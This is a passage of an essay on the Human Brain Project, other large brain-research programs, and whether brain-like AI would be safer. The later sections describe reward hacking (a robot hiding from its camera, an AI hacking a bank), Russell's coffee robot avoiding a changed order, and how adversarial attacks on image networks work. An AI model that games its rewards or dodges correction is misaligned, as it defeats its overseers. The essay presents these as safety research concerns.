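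The new plan also ended research on monkeys and cut back other experiments. The remaining neuroscience was mostly simulation, brain atlases and a large database of existing measurements. Frégnac and Laurent did not object to simulation itself, but they argued that a simulation should test a definite hypothesis and that experiments should then correct it. Without that loop, they thought, the database would be a waste of time and money.

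Their argument also applies to the hope for intelligent machines. Cognitive neuroscientists study what brains can do, so they were the people most likely to supply tasks for testing a simulated brain. The project's models already lacked such tasks when the executive removed these scientists from it.

Markram later described the dispute as one over funding for different parts of the project. That was probably part of it, since any director of a large project has to make cuts that somebody will resent. But the people making these cuts led parts of the project that kept their funding, and those who lost funding had nobody independent to appeal to.

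### The open letter and the mediation

On 7 July 2014, 154 scientists sent the Commission a protest, the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which more than 800 people eventually signed. They wrote that many laboratories had refused from the start to join because the project's approach was too narrow, and that the second-phase plan narrowed it further. They asked for an open review of the science and the management. If the Commission could not provide one, they wanted it to give the money to individual researchers through competitive grants.

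The signatories also threatened a boycott, pledging not to apply for "partnering projects". The threat was serious because these projects were supposed to bring in half the budget. The Commission was to pay about €50 million a year for the core project, and researchers across Europe were supposed to raise another €50 million a year for the partnering projects, mainly from their own governments. Frégnac and Laurent called this second half "entirely hypothetical".

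In its reply, quoted in New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*, the project said its members were "saddened" and invited the signatories to talk. Markram told Nature that the critics were a minority of the participants and that complaints about transparency were "entirely groundless", but he accepted proposals from the project's advisory boards for an elected executive with three-year terms and a chair who did not lead a subproject. Meier said his computing section was happy, and wondered whether biologists were less used than physicists to projects of this size. That may be part of the explanation, but his section had not lost its place in the project.

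The board of directors began a mediation process in September 2014 under Wolfgang Marquardt, who chaired the Jülich research centre in Germany. The mediation committee included people from inside and outside the project. Research Professional News dates the committee's report to 19 March 2015, and Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) covered it on 24 March. Pipa and colleagues date the report to March 2014, as do slides that the Human Brain Project (2015) prepared for its funders, but that can't be right because the letter that led to the report was written four months later.

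The mediators largely agreed with the critics. They made six scientific recommendations:

- Set concrete long-term objectives that the project could achieve in the time it had.
- Work on fewer activities, in order of priority.
- Develop several models that complement each other and cover different scales of the brain, along with the computing platforms to run them.
- Bring cognitive and systems neuroscience back into the project.
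- Reserve part of the budget for open competitions, so that outsiders could join.
- Describe the project's mission clearly and faithfully.

The last of these was a response to the promises that had helped the project win the competition. According to Theil, the mediators wrote that the project had raised "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases, and had lost scientific credibility as a result.

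The Commission ran its own review that month, using a panel whose members it did not name publicly. Grant, in *Human Brain Project Reviewed*, summed up the panel's message as reform or die. In slides for its funders, the project described what seems to be the same review as "positive" and said it had met many of its expected goals. Both accounts could be accurate, since reviewers can praise the first year's work and still demand new management. But anyone who relied on the slides would have missed the demand for reform, which was the more important part of the review.

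### From a simulated brain to a research infrastructure

The board of directors voted on 26 February 2015, without waiting for the final report, to disband the executive and took over its duties, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015).

In May 2015 the Human Brain Project announced a competition for new work on systems and cognitive neuroscience (Human Brain Project, 2015). It offered €8.9 million, a tenth of the EU's grant for the next phase. Four teams won in September, and the new phase began in April 2016, 21 months after the open letter. From then on, every group, including Markram's, had to reapply for funding every two years.

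Some scientists stayed away from the project. Frégnac said in Scientific American's *Troubled Billion-Euro Brain Project Secures Another 3 Years' Funding* that it was much too early to judge the reforms. The neuroanatomist Katrin Amunts, who later became the project's scientific research director, was more hopeful because the project had agreed to focus on memory, visual processing, consciousness and the sleep-wake cycle.

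The repairs also caused problems. Pipa and colleagues found that the abrupt change of research groups made the work on cognition less coherent and harder to connect to the rest of the project. Senior management changed several more times between 2016 and 2020. The project opened six computing platforms in 2016, covering areas such as simulation, robotics and medical data, but Amunts acknowledged that they were "rather independent" at first.

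In its last three years, the project combined the platforms into EBRAINS. According to its own chronology, EBRAINS became a separate legal body in August 2019 and took over coordination from Markram's institution, EPFL, in March 2021, more than seven years after the project began.

The turn to infrastructure saved the original plan's aim of building shared tools and databases, which hardly anyone had opposed. Dayan and Zachary Mainen, who helped to organise the open letter, had both supported it. But infrastructure needs money every year. In March 2023 the Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running. It reopened the call in June and awarded the money in January 2024, for a period ending in 2026.

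### Where the €607 million came from

The project's slides make it possible to settle how much the EU paid. They list planned grants for the four phases that went ahead, in millions of euros:

54 + 89 + 88 + 150 = 381

Scientific American mentions a further €25 million from the EU for supercomputing and data storage, awarded in 2018:

381 + 25 = 406

Scientific American gives the same figure for the EU contribution, which confirms that Pipa and colleagues were wrong to describe the whole €607 million as EU funding.

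That leaves about €201 million from partners. The original plan was for €500 million from each side, so the EU paid about 81 per cent of its intended share and the partners about 40 per cent. The slides also list another EU grant of €100 million for 2023 to 2025, which would have covered the EU's shortfall, but the project ended before the grant could begin.

The shortfall was no surprise, because the mediators had warned of reduced EU funding, widening scientific goals and national agencies that were reluctant to become partners. The boycott probably made it worse, though nobody has worked out by how much. The project was announced as costing a billion euros, but the Commission had committed less than half a billion, and the rest depended on funders who had not yet agreed to pay.

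### What the official verdict measured

EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* calls the conclusion of the Commission's ten-year assessment "strongly positive", which is a fair description. Pipa and colleagues credit the project with a new paradigm of "digital neuroscience" and report that it exceeded its targets on 9 of 15 performance indicators. They don't list all 15 or say how it did on the other six.

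The indicators tracked the project's performance and the use of EBRAINS. The project did especially well on the number of institutions that used EBRAINS and the number that contributed data and models to it. These are sensible measures for an infrastructure, which is built to be used, but they don't measure whether scientists understand the brain any better. Nor do the assessment's other totals, which include more than 3,000 publications, 92 patent applications and 12 new companies.

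Pipa and colleagues warn that the EBRAINS user counts may be biased because they don't separate out people who logged in only once.

The five assessors came from outside the project, but they had all taken part in the Commission's regular reviews of it. Commission officials assisted them, and the three interviewees they name, including Amunts, held leading positions in the project. The assessors were therefore looking back on a project they had been advising on for years, and its critics seem to have had little part in the process, though this doesn't make the findings wrong.

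The detailed chapters are more critical than the summary. The summary praises "remarkable advances" in AI and other fields, but the chapter on brain-inspired AI notes that the original proposal didn't mention AI. Small groups of scientists later ran separate experiments in parallel. Pipa and colleagues found this work "quite fragmented", with little direct effect on the applications the proposal had foreseen. Few of the results had reached EBRAINS.

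The chapter is a better guide than the summary because it gives reasons. Even so, machine intelligence was part of the plan, since the proposal included chips that would learn like a brain and robots controlled by brain models. The planners had expected intelligent technology to come from the brain research. When AI advanced by another route, they added AI as a new topic but set no target that would have shown whether brain-inspired methods were any better.

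Critics outside the assessment made broader complaints. Frégnac told Scientific American in 2023 that he saw "bits of the brain" but not the brain. Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist who signed the open letter and left the project, had expected ten years of work to produce a conceptual breakthrough. David Hansel, a neuroscientist who also signed the letter, said the project never had a list of important and reasonable questions.

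Markram replied that some neuroscientists had not been ready to unite behind a single vision. Amunts said that a project of this size has to learn as it goes, and that brain research has to cover many levels at once. John Ngai, who directs the US BRAIN Initiative, defended the emphasis on gathering data, arguing that big science need not be a moonshot when the steps towards the goal are uncertain. Ngai's own program takes a similar approach, so he had an interest in defending it. But his argument works well for the project's brain atlas, which remains useful whichever theory of the brain turns out to be right. It is a weaker answer to Hansel, because researchers can gather data and still decide which questions come first.

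The critics thought the project too narrow in 2014 and too scattered in 2023. Both times, they wanted a short list of questions that people with different theories could all work on. The project had no such list under Markram or after him.

### Staged targets at SyNAPSE

DARPA, by contrast, hired competing contractors for SyNAPSE and set technical targets for each stage. The contractors were to build a single electronic synapse first, then small circuits, then a chip with about a million neurons, and finally a system of around 100 million neurons that controlled a robot.

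IBM's TrueNorth met the target for neurons on a single chip but not the target for synapses. HRL Laboratories, the rival contractor, built a much smaller chip with 576 neurons, which flew on a small drone in 2014. Nobody built the 100-million-neuron robot. The closest system was one IBM completed for the US Air Force in 2018, with 64 chips and 64 million neurons.

The targets only loosely included usefulness. DARPA wanted the systems to perform in virtual environments, first at the level of a mouse and then of a cat. But there is no agreed way to score a machine against a cat, whereas neurons are easy to count. In 2009 IBM's team announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, with 1.6 billion neurons, but it could not do anything a cat can do. Markram wrote to IBM to denounce the announcement as a publicity stunt because the model neurons were extremely simple. He was right that a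 large simulation is not necessarily a capable one, though the same objection applies to a detailed simulation that performs no task.

The main targets also did not require the chips to beat ordinary processors at a job customers wanted done, so a contractor could meet them and still have no market for its chips. But this approach let outsiders tell what each team had achieved, and it let DARPA end the program after a few years at a fraction of the Human Brain Project's cost.

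### Tools first in the United States, a state priority in China

The BRAIN Initiative also began with an ambitious proposal, made by a group of scientists in 2012, to record every spike from every neuron in whole brain circuits. When President Obama announced the initiative in 2013, many American neuroscientists worried, as their European colleagues did, that it would take money from other research to pursue an unattainable goal.

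The National Institutes of Health asked a panel of 15 brain experts to define the program, which they did over about a year that included public workshops. Their June 2014 plan called for researchers to spend roughly five years developing better tools to identify, record and control neurons, and the next five using them to make discoveries. The panel recommended $400 million a year for the first period and $500 million a year for the second, or $4.5 billion in all. Teams would compete for grants through ordinary peer review.

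This plan didn't promise to produce AI or depend on any one theory of the brain, and one tool could fail without stopping the rest of the work. In 2023, teams it had funded published a catalogue of more than 3,000 types of human brain cell, one of its clearest successes. But a program for better tools has no natural end point, so its supporters have to keep persuading Congress to fund it.

China's government committed to brain science and brain-inspired research in its five-year plan for 2016 to 2020, which listed them among the country's major scientific projects. Chinese scientists describe the program as one body with two wings, where the body is basic research on cognition and the wings are the treatment of brain disease and brain-inspired computing. Scientific American gives 2021 as the starting date because large-scale funding began only then, with a first call worth about 3 billion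 yuan.

A state priority can protect a field from changes in fashion, which matters for research that takes decades. But "brain-inspired AI" is too vague to be a target, because it doesn't specify what a system should be able to do or what it should do better than existing ones. China also backed scaled deep learning, which companies such as Alibaba used to develop models. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences later added spikes to one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Because China backed both approaches, being wrong about either would do it much less harm.

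### Two comparisons from outside brain research

Defenders of the Human Brain Project often compared it to the Human Genome Project, which biologists had also criticised at the start. The genome project ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost roughly $3 billion. Its goal was to read the sequence of about 3 billion chemical letters in human DNA, so anyone could work out what fraction was finished. The organisers also set an accuracy standard of no more than one error in 10,000 letters, and practised on smaller genomes such as those of yeast and the worm *C. elegans*.

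Frégnac and Laurent reject the comparison, correctly noting that the genome project had a well-defined goal and that its obstacles were mostly technological. Because progress towards the goal could be counted, a private company, Celera, was able to enter the race in 1998, and the competition sped up the work. When the organisers declared the sequence complete in 2003, about 8 per cent of the genome was still missing, but scientists knew which parts and filled in the last gaps in 2022.

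A countable goal doesn't guarantee the benefits people hope for. Many of the medical advances promised from sequencing the genome arrived much later than expected, because researchers can know the sequence without knowing what it does. The nearest equivalent in neuroscience is a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. Progress on a connectome can also be counted, but researchers could complete one without knowing what the connections do.

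Japan's Fifth Generation project took nothing from the brain but failed for similar reasons. The Japanese trade ministry launched it in 1982 to build computers that could reason with knowledge and converse in ordinary language, and spent about 54 billion yen, or some $400 million, over the next decade. The planners chose at the outset to use logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. The engineers therefore designed special parallel machines for it, aiming for 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second.

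The machines reached roughly the lower end of that range. But ordinary computers had improved so quickly that few customers wanted specialized ones, and fast inference did not produce the promised intelligence. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. The project had met a measurable target that turned out to be the wrong one, much as SyNAPSE did with its neuron counts.

### Separating the causes

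The graphene flagship is the closest thing to a control for the Human Brain Project. It won the same competition, with the same secret jury and about the same promised budget, but caused little controversy, so secrecy and size alone were not enough to cause a crisis. It differed from the brain project in that its researchers were developing uses for a known material and all of its subproject leaders sat on the executive board. Because it differed in both ways at once, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

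The programs lacked a clear endpoint mostly because nobody knows which details of the brain matter or what a complete explanation would look like. Planners can count neurons, maps or users, but they can't measure degrees of understanding. The BRAIN Initiative faced the same problem even though it was better governed, and it coped by aiming to develop tools.

Inflated promises come from the way governments fund large projects. The Fifth Generation project made such promises too. Thomas Insel, who helped organise the BRAIN Initiative, told Theil that members of Congress always want to hear about a new idea. Fragmentation is also common when an organisation has to coordinate 155 institutions, although neuroscience was fragmented long before 2013.

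Having a single dominant leader led to the removal of cognitive neuroscience, conflicts of interest and a loss of trust. These faults were serious, but the board could begin to correct them with one vote. The project was better run afterwards, yet it still produced no conceptual breakthrough and no competitive AI. Markram's management therefore explains the 2014 crisis much better than it explains the project's failure to emulate the brain's abilities.

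Committing to one theory is a separate problem from having one leader. The Fifth Generation project had no comparable management scandal, but its early choice of logic programming still decided its fate. Stubborn belief in one theory isn't always a mistake. Geoffrey Hinton and a few others kept working on neural networks for decades while most of their field pursued other approaches. But they didn't control their rivals' funding, and when they had strong results, a public contest let everyone else check them.

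## Why might brain-like AI be safer, and why might it be more dangerous?

People who recommend brain-like AI for safety want to copy different things. Some would emulate a person, expecting the emulation to keep human values. Others would copy only the circuits behind human social instincts, or only the way people see and hear. Jeff Hawkins, whose theory underlies the Thousand Brains Project, would copy the part of the brain that learns and leave out the parts that produce drives such as hunger and fear.

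These ideas need separate arguments, and two of them conflict. The brain regions Hawkins would leave out are probably the ones that make people care about each other.

### Eight proposals

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) collects the main ways neuroscience might help make AI safer. Many of the ideas were at an early stage and came from white papers, blog posts and short talks. The paper sorts the ideas by the kind of safety they might improve: robustness, specification (giving a system the goals its designers intended) or assurance (being able to check that it works as intended). Proposals to simulate a whole mind aim at all three.

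| Proposal | What researchers would do | Intended benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer the senses | Train networks to predict how neurons respond to sights and sounds, find out what makes perception reliable, and build it into AI | Robustness |
| Build embodied digital twins | Train models on recordings of brain activity and behaviour, then give them virtual bodies | Simulated mind |
| Build biophysically detailed models | Simulate brains from measurements of their wiring and activity | Simulated mind |
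| Develop better cognitive architectures | Scale up models that treat thinking as reasoning about probabilities | Simulated mind, assurance |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Adjust existing models so that they represent the world more as people do | Specification, robustness |
| Build an evolutionary curriculum | Train AI in stages that follow the evolution of animals | Specification |
| Infer the brain's loss functions | Work out what the brain's learning optimises and what it finds rewarding | Specification |
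| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Study AI models with methods developed for brains | Assurance |

Fine-tuning on brain data and borrowing neuroscientists' methods are add-on paths, since both work on mainstream models. Simulating a mind is a replacement path, so it faces the difficulty of catching up with those models. Mineault and colleagues prefer approaches that improve safety without greatly increasing what AI can do, and they warn that some ways of copying the brain could raise the risks.

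### Would an emulated person have human values?

The argument for emulation starts from the idea that a person's values depend on physical processes in the brain. If a computer reproduces those processes in enough detail, it should reproduce the values too, without anyone having to write them down. The technical premises come from the 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which was mainly a feasibility study, not a safety plan. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that a computer can run the relevant processes, and that differences below some level of detail don't matter.

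It also distinguished emulating a typical human brain from emulating a particular person's brain. The safety argument depends on the second, because averaging across brains would lose a person's values, as it would their learned skills. An emulation of a particular adult would start with a character that other people already know.

Mineault and colleagues write that people could use their ordinary intuitions about other people to predict what an emulation would do, and could work with it naturally. Its failures might also resemble human ones. These practical advantages are the most persuasive part of the case, because people have far more practice judging each other than judging an unfamiliar kind of mind.

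But people are not reliably safe. Baldi and Segerie, who compare the safety of human and artificial intelligence, point to wars and genocides and argue that societies cope by placing layers of safeguards around each person. The first layer is innate empathy, followed by parents and other role models, explicit moral principles, laws, monitoring by other people, and finally police and prisons. They write that even with all these layers, neither nature nor nurture has entirely solved the problem.

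An emulation of a person's brain would keep that person's empathy and whatever their upbringing had left in their synapses. Social restraints would fit it badly, because societies developed them for people who have one body and can't duplicate themselves. Baldi and Segerie note that AI systems can be copied quickly and exactly. A thousand copies of one person would share that person's blind spots, and they might not restrain each other as a thousand different people would.

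Copying a good person would help only up to a point. Mineault and colleagues observe that even copying someone as admired as Gandhi would raise hard questions about identity and values. Identical twins can lead very different lives, so a faithful copy might also change if its circumstances did. Engineers would want to test for this by pausing, editing and restarting the copy many times. But if the copy is a person, the moral rules that protect people would forbid much of this testing.

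This doesn't rule out emulation, because it should be compared with other kinds of AI, not with a perfectly safe system. An emulated person with ordinary faults could be safer than an AI whose goals nobody understands.

### What if the work produced something else first?

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom raised an objection to pursuing emulation that applies even if emulations would be safe. Researchers would learn a lot about the brain before they could copy one. Somebody might use that partial knowledge to build a capable but poorly understood AI that borrows some of the brain's methods but has no human character. Bostrom called this "neuromorphic AI", though it need not run on a neuromorphic chip. He also pointed out that even after creating emulations, people would probably still have to get through the development of more advanced AI.

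Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose that developing advanced AI directly carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. If emulations come first, they carry a risk of 10 per cent, but they help with the later work and reduce its risk to 20 per cent. The total risk is then

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28 per cent

which is slightly better than 30. Now suppose that half the time, the push for emulation produces brain-derived AI first, with a risk of 40 per cent:

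0.5 × 28 + 0.5 × 40 = 34 per cent

In this example, trying to build emulations makes things worse, even though having them would help. A funder who wants to speed up protective technology therefore has to consider what a program is likely to produce along the way.

The brain-inspired programs so far give Bostrom's worry little support, since neither MICrONS nor Blue Brain led to a capable AI. But both programs were far from emulation, and his argument is about what happens as researchers get closer to it.

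### The learning algorithm and the reward function

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has worked out in detail which partial knowledge of the brain would be dangerous. His online series, first published in 2022 and revised in January 2026, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can.

Byrnes (2026), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, divides the brain into two parts by how they get their abilities. The Learning Subsystem is more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume and includes the cortex and hippocampus. Its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its basic reactions come from the genes. For example, mice appear to have a brainstem circuit that detects a bird overhead and makes them run,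 even if they have never learned about birds.

The Steering Subsystem also sends rewards to the Learning Subsystem. In Byrnes's simplified example, people and squirrels have similar learning algorithms, but a person's brainstem rewards social status and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts.

Two delivery robots show why the distinction matters for safety. They can take a path that lasts 10 minutes or a 6-minute shortcut across a flower bed. Both keep an estimate of how good each route is, starting at 0, and update it with the same rule:

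new estimate = old estimate + 0.5 × (reward − old estimate)

One robot loses a point for every minute. The other also loses 10 points whenever its camera detects crushed flowers. After each robot has tried both routes twice, the estimates are:

| | Path | Shortcut | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for speed only | −7.5 | −4.5 | Shortcut |
| Reward for speed and intact flowers | −7.5 | −12 | Path |

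The robots have the same learning algorithm and the same experience but develop opposite habits. With a better algorithm, the first robot would only learn to flatten the flowers sooner. A better algorithm could even cause trouble in the second robot, whose designers cared about the flowers but based its reward on what a camera detects. That robot might learn to avoid the penalty by approaching from an angle where the camera can't see the flowers.

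This is why Byrnes considers research on the brain's rewards more valuable for safety than research on its learning algorithm. Knowing how the brain learns would make an AI more capable whatever its goals were, while knowing how the brain rewards kindness might help someone build a kind AI. In his list of research priorities, he gives five stars out of five to "reverse-engineering" human social instincts and four to designing reward functions in general. He has the impression that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on how brains learn from rewards and almost none directly about what the reward function is. Experimenters rarely need to ask, because rats reliably like cheese and dislike electric shocks.

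The ranking is sensible, although knowledge of rewards can add risk as well as reduce it. Byrnes expects that a general learner would need some built-in drives, such as curiosity, just to become capable, so a researcher who worked out those drives would also speed up AI.

Byrnes's account of the brain is also disputed. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists, and some prominent cognitive scientists, would probably reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, because they think it has specialised abilities built in. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, whose author had suggested in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals, calls Byrnes's theory a "remarkable synthesis". The dispute matters a great deal for anyone who wants to copy the brain, but less for the warning about AI, because programmers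 can change an AI's rewards without changing its learning algorithm, as with the two robots.

### Could an AI inherit social instincts?

Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, proposed basing an AI's goals on the emotions that people share with other mammals. They give the example of a waste-management system that is told to reduce pollution and dumps the pollution just outside the range of its sensors. Its designers had assumed their meaning was obvious. An AI that began with a rough model of human values might need fewer examples to learn the rest, and so make fewer harmful mistakes while learning.

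Sarma and colleagues divide values into reward systems common to all mammals, human additions such as loyalty to a group, and the results of thousands of years of thought and culture. Their list of mammalian systems includes care and play, but also rage, fear and lust, so copying all of them would be a bad idea. They also want to simulate worms, flies and fish with bodies in virtual worlds, then give these simulated animals the safety tests that researchers use for AI. One test would compare how easily different species fall into addiction, which resembles an AI exploiting a flaw in its rewards. They present no experiments, and they acknowledge a basic obstacle, which is that many findings in psychology and biology have proved hard to reproduce.

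Byrnes develops a more specific version in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 12. Two paths forward*. In his "controlled AGI" path, designers decide what the system should want and try to give it exactly that goal. In his "social-instinct AGI" path, they copy the innate drives that lead people to sometimes behave altruistically, and let the system form its own goals through experience. They would presumably edit the drives first to weaken the pleasure people take in others' misfortunes and perhaps strengthen compassion. Byrnes recommends working on both paths but is somewhat more optimistic about social instincts, because humans show that the approach can work.

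A good upbringing would not be enough to make a brain-like AI safe if it lacked the right instincts. Some wolves and chimpanzees raised with great affection have gone on to maul people. A brain-like AI would also keep learning after it left its makers' supervision, so the habits they taught it might not last.

Intelligence would not supply the missing motives either. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from rewards. If its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never start "fighting for justice". He adds that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociable behaviour, and others that control aggression. This is good evidence that evolution built some social behaviour into the brain, but weaker evidence about human morality, which involves abstract ideas that no rodent has.

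### Why a capable learner might come first

The main danger in Byrnes's account is that researchers may build a capable AI without compassion. They need the learning algorithm and a few basic drives to make an AI capable, but they don't need compassion, so they will probably leave it until later and may not manage to add it at all.

As evidence that general intelligence doesn't require ordinary social instincts, he describes, partly from personal acquaintance, highly capable sociopaths who can explain what is fair and carry out complicated plans but don't care about fairness. Comparisons between species suggest that flexible intelligence needs a large Learning Subsystem, but it's much less clear that it needs kindness. The telencephalon, which contains most of that subsystem, makes up 87 per cent of the brain in humans, 79 per cent in chimpanzees and 22 per cent in frogs.

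Programmers would have to replace human drives with something else, and a commercial goal would be the obvious choice. Byrnes imagines a company that rewards its AI for increasing a bank balance. This would work well until the AI became clever enough to borrow the money or hack the bank. He therefore expects brain-like AGI to have "radically nonhuman" motives by default. Much of his series is about how to prevent brain-like AI from going wrong, and he does not present it as a safe alternative to today's systems.

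Copying only some human instincts would make an AI's behaviour harder to predict. If an AI resembled people in every respect, its makers could predict its behaviour by looking at people. But it would almost certainly differ in its body, its upbringing and perhaps its intelligence, and Byrnes thinks researchers might realistically understand only a fifth of the relevant circuitry. They would then need a detailed theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce moral behaviour, and no such theory exists. The brainstem has no concept of friendship, for instance, so neuroscientists would have to explain how a simple circuit comes to reward it.

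Recordings of brain activity may not supply the answer. Mineault and colleagues found that vision scores had barely moved in six years on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks artificial networks by how well they match brain activity. They also cite a study of people listening to English podcasts, in which a network trained to predict the next word matched the listeners' brain activity no better than one trained to translate German into English. As with models of brain tissue, recordings that fit such different networks equally well can't show which one is right.

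Even if this work succeeds, other developers might not copy the instincts faithfully. Byrnes expects competition to favour selfish and ruthless versions over generous ones.

He thinks brain-like AGI would be harder to make safe than large language models in one respect. Those models gain most of their abilities by imitating human writing, which he believes helps them follow instructions in a common-sense way. A brain-like AI would depend much more on rewards and would keep changing as it learned, so researchers who had identified its goals might have to check them again later. This difference has narrowed, since the developers of mainstream models now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

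### Would human-like perception fail more safely?

Artificial vision can fail in ways that look absurd to people. Mineault and colleagues show a photograph of a chihuahua that a standard network labels a microwave with high confidence, after a change too small for a person to see. Attackers can find such changes even without access to a network's inner workings. The same weakness could cause a fatal accident in a car or robot that relies on artificial vision.

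One explanation is that networks learn any pattern that helps them answer correctly in training, including fragile patterns that people ignore. Evolution has had a very long time to favour animals that rely on more reliable patterns. Mineault and colleagues therefore propose building a "digital twin" of a sensory system, an artificial network that predicts how real neurons respond to images or sounds. Researchers could study the twin far more freely than an animal and try to transfer whatever makes the animal's perception reliable to AI systems.

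The approach might also help an AI understand instructions. Someone who tells a robot to keep away from the edge assumes the robot sees the same edge. If the two divide up the scene differently, the robot could misinterpret an order that is clear to the person.

This argument depends on fewer assumptions than the others, because it requires neither a copied person nor an understanding of morality. The safety benefit would also be smaller, since human-like perception would not correct harmful goals, and an AI that used it to pursue such goals would do so more reliably. Experiments are needed to determine whether brain data make networks more robust.

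Human-like mistakes may not always be preferable, either. They are easier for designers to anticipate and plan for. But if an AI misses a hazard for the same reasons a person would, its human supervisor is likely to miss it too. A machine that makes different mistakes from its supervisor can be a better partner, provided its mistakes aren't as wild as the microwave error.

### Hawkins's case for leaving out the old brain

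Hawkins, in *A Thousand Brains*, argues that intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world, and that the neocortex, the large outer sheet of the brain, learns this model. He compares the model to a map, which can show someone how to reach a place but has no goals of its own. He attributes greed, aggression and the will to survive to what he calls the old brain, so on his account engineers who copy only the neocortex should get intelligence without these drives.

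Hawkins doubts that a machine would accept one order and then resist all later ones, because somebody would have to design it that way. He also thinks a machine could not stop people from switching it off unless it controlled a vast share of the world's communications, production and transport. He expects engineers to add safeguards, much as carmakers add automatic brakes.

Byrnes agrees with much of this. Hawkins's work helped shape his own theory, although he rejects the terms "old brain" and "new brain" because the earliest vertebrates had simple versions of both. He also agrees that a learner without rewards has no goals, but he objects that nobody plans to build only such a learner. Hawkins himself wants intelligent robots to build a settlement on Mars, and says that they would need goals, or they might just lie around in the sunlight. Once engineers add a source of motivation, the safety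 of the cortex on its own is very little evidence that the complete machine is safe.

Even harmless motives can cause trouble. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose its owner is about to change the order to tea. The robot predicts that it won't fetch the coffee after the change. It still judges its plans by whether they lead to coffee, so a plan to avoid hearing the new order scores well, even though nobody programmed the robot to disobey. Many different goals give a system reasons to protect itself and gain resources, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence.

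Byrnes thinks this depends on a system having preferences about how the world turns out, especially in the distant future. But he argues that a system without such preferences would get little done, and that a less cautious company would soon overtake the one that built it.

Hawkins's argument is stronger for a machine that only answers questions and leaves people to decide what to do with the answers. Language models offer a partial test of whether developers will keep machines in that role. Pretraining gives these models no obvious goals beyond prediction, but developers turned them into agents because agents were more useful. That history supports Byrnes's view that developers will not limit such a machine to answering questions.

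### What each argument needs to know about the brain

The arguments need different knowledge, and the large programs collected some kinds much more eagerly than others.

| Argument | Knowledge it needs | Closest past work |
|---|---|---|
| An emulated person would keep human values | Wiring, chemistry and activity of one human brain, and how its synapses change | MICrONS combined wiring and activity, but only for a small piece of one mouse's cortex |
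| Copied instincts would give an AI concern for others | What triggers the reward circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and how they shape learning | The BRAIN Initiative's tools and cell catalogue; no program made these circuits its main target |
| Human-like perception would fail more safely | How the senses represent the world, and what makes them reliable | MICrONS and the related network that predicted a mouse's responses to video |
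| A learner without the old drives would be harmless | The learning algorithm of the neocortex, and a safe way to motivate the finished machine | The Thousand Brains Project, for the algorithm only |

Perception has fared best because vision is easy to study in the laboratory, which is partly why MICrONS chose it. Emulation has benefited from better tools for mapping and recording, but Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project worked mostly with averages over many brains, which would not preserve any one person's character.

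The greatest mismatch concerns social instincts. Sarma and colleagues described the Human Brain Project as an attempt to extend Blue Brain's methods to the whole human cerebral cortex. On Byrnes's theory, the cortex is the part of the brain that learns, so even complete success would have taught researchers more about capability than about social instincts. The BRAIN Initiative is a partial exception, because researchers can use its tools on any brain region, including the hypothalamus.

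The Thousand Brains Project also emphasises the cortex. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) presents it as an "alternative, complementary form" of AI for machines that have to act in the real world. When markellingsen asked on the project's forum whether its systems would be amoral (*Is the Thousand Brains Project creating mechanisms akin to the prefrontal cortex?*), the reply was that the team was focusing mainly on the sensory areas of the neocortex. Starting there is reasonable for a project about recognising objects, but it leaves the choice of motives to whoever builds the finished machine.

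## Are brain-like models more robust or easier to understand in tests?

Researchers have tested the argument about perception much more than the arguments about values and motives, because they can easily measure how often a network misclassifies images. Several experiments found that adding components modelled on the brain, or data recorded from it, made ordinary image networks more robust. The gains look smaller when compared with the best conventional defence, and nobody has shown them on a leading AI model. There is even less evidence that resembling a brain makes a model easier to understand.

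### How researchers attack a network

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an image that makes a network misclassify it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and uses backpropagation to find how the error depends on each pixel. The attacker then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, and usually repeats this many times.

Tiny shifts can have a large effect because an image contains so many numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Suppose a network adds them all up, giving each a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker moves every number by 1/255 of its range, always in the harmful direction, the total changes by

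150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the total by about 0.015. A network can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail under attack.

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter images to fool the network during training and teach it to label them correctly. This takes a lot of computing power and often lowers accuracy on normal images, but it works. Researchers should compare a brain-inspired defence with adversarial training as well as with an undefended network.

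### A front end modelled on visual cortex

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) compared 30 image networks with recordings from macaque monkeys' primary visual cortex (V1), the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. Networks that better predicted the activity of V1 neurons were also harder to attack, with a correlation of 0.85. To test whether a closer match to V1 would make a network more robust, the team replaced the first layers of a standard network with a fixed model of V1.

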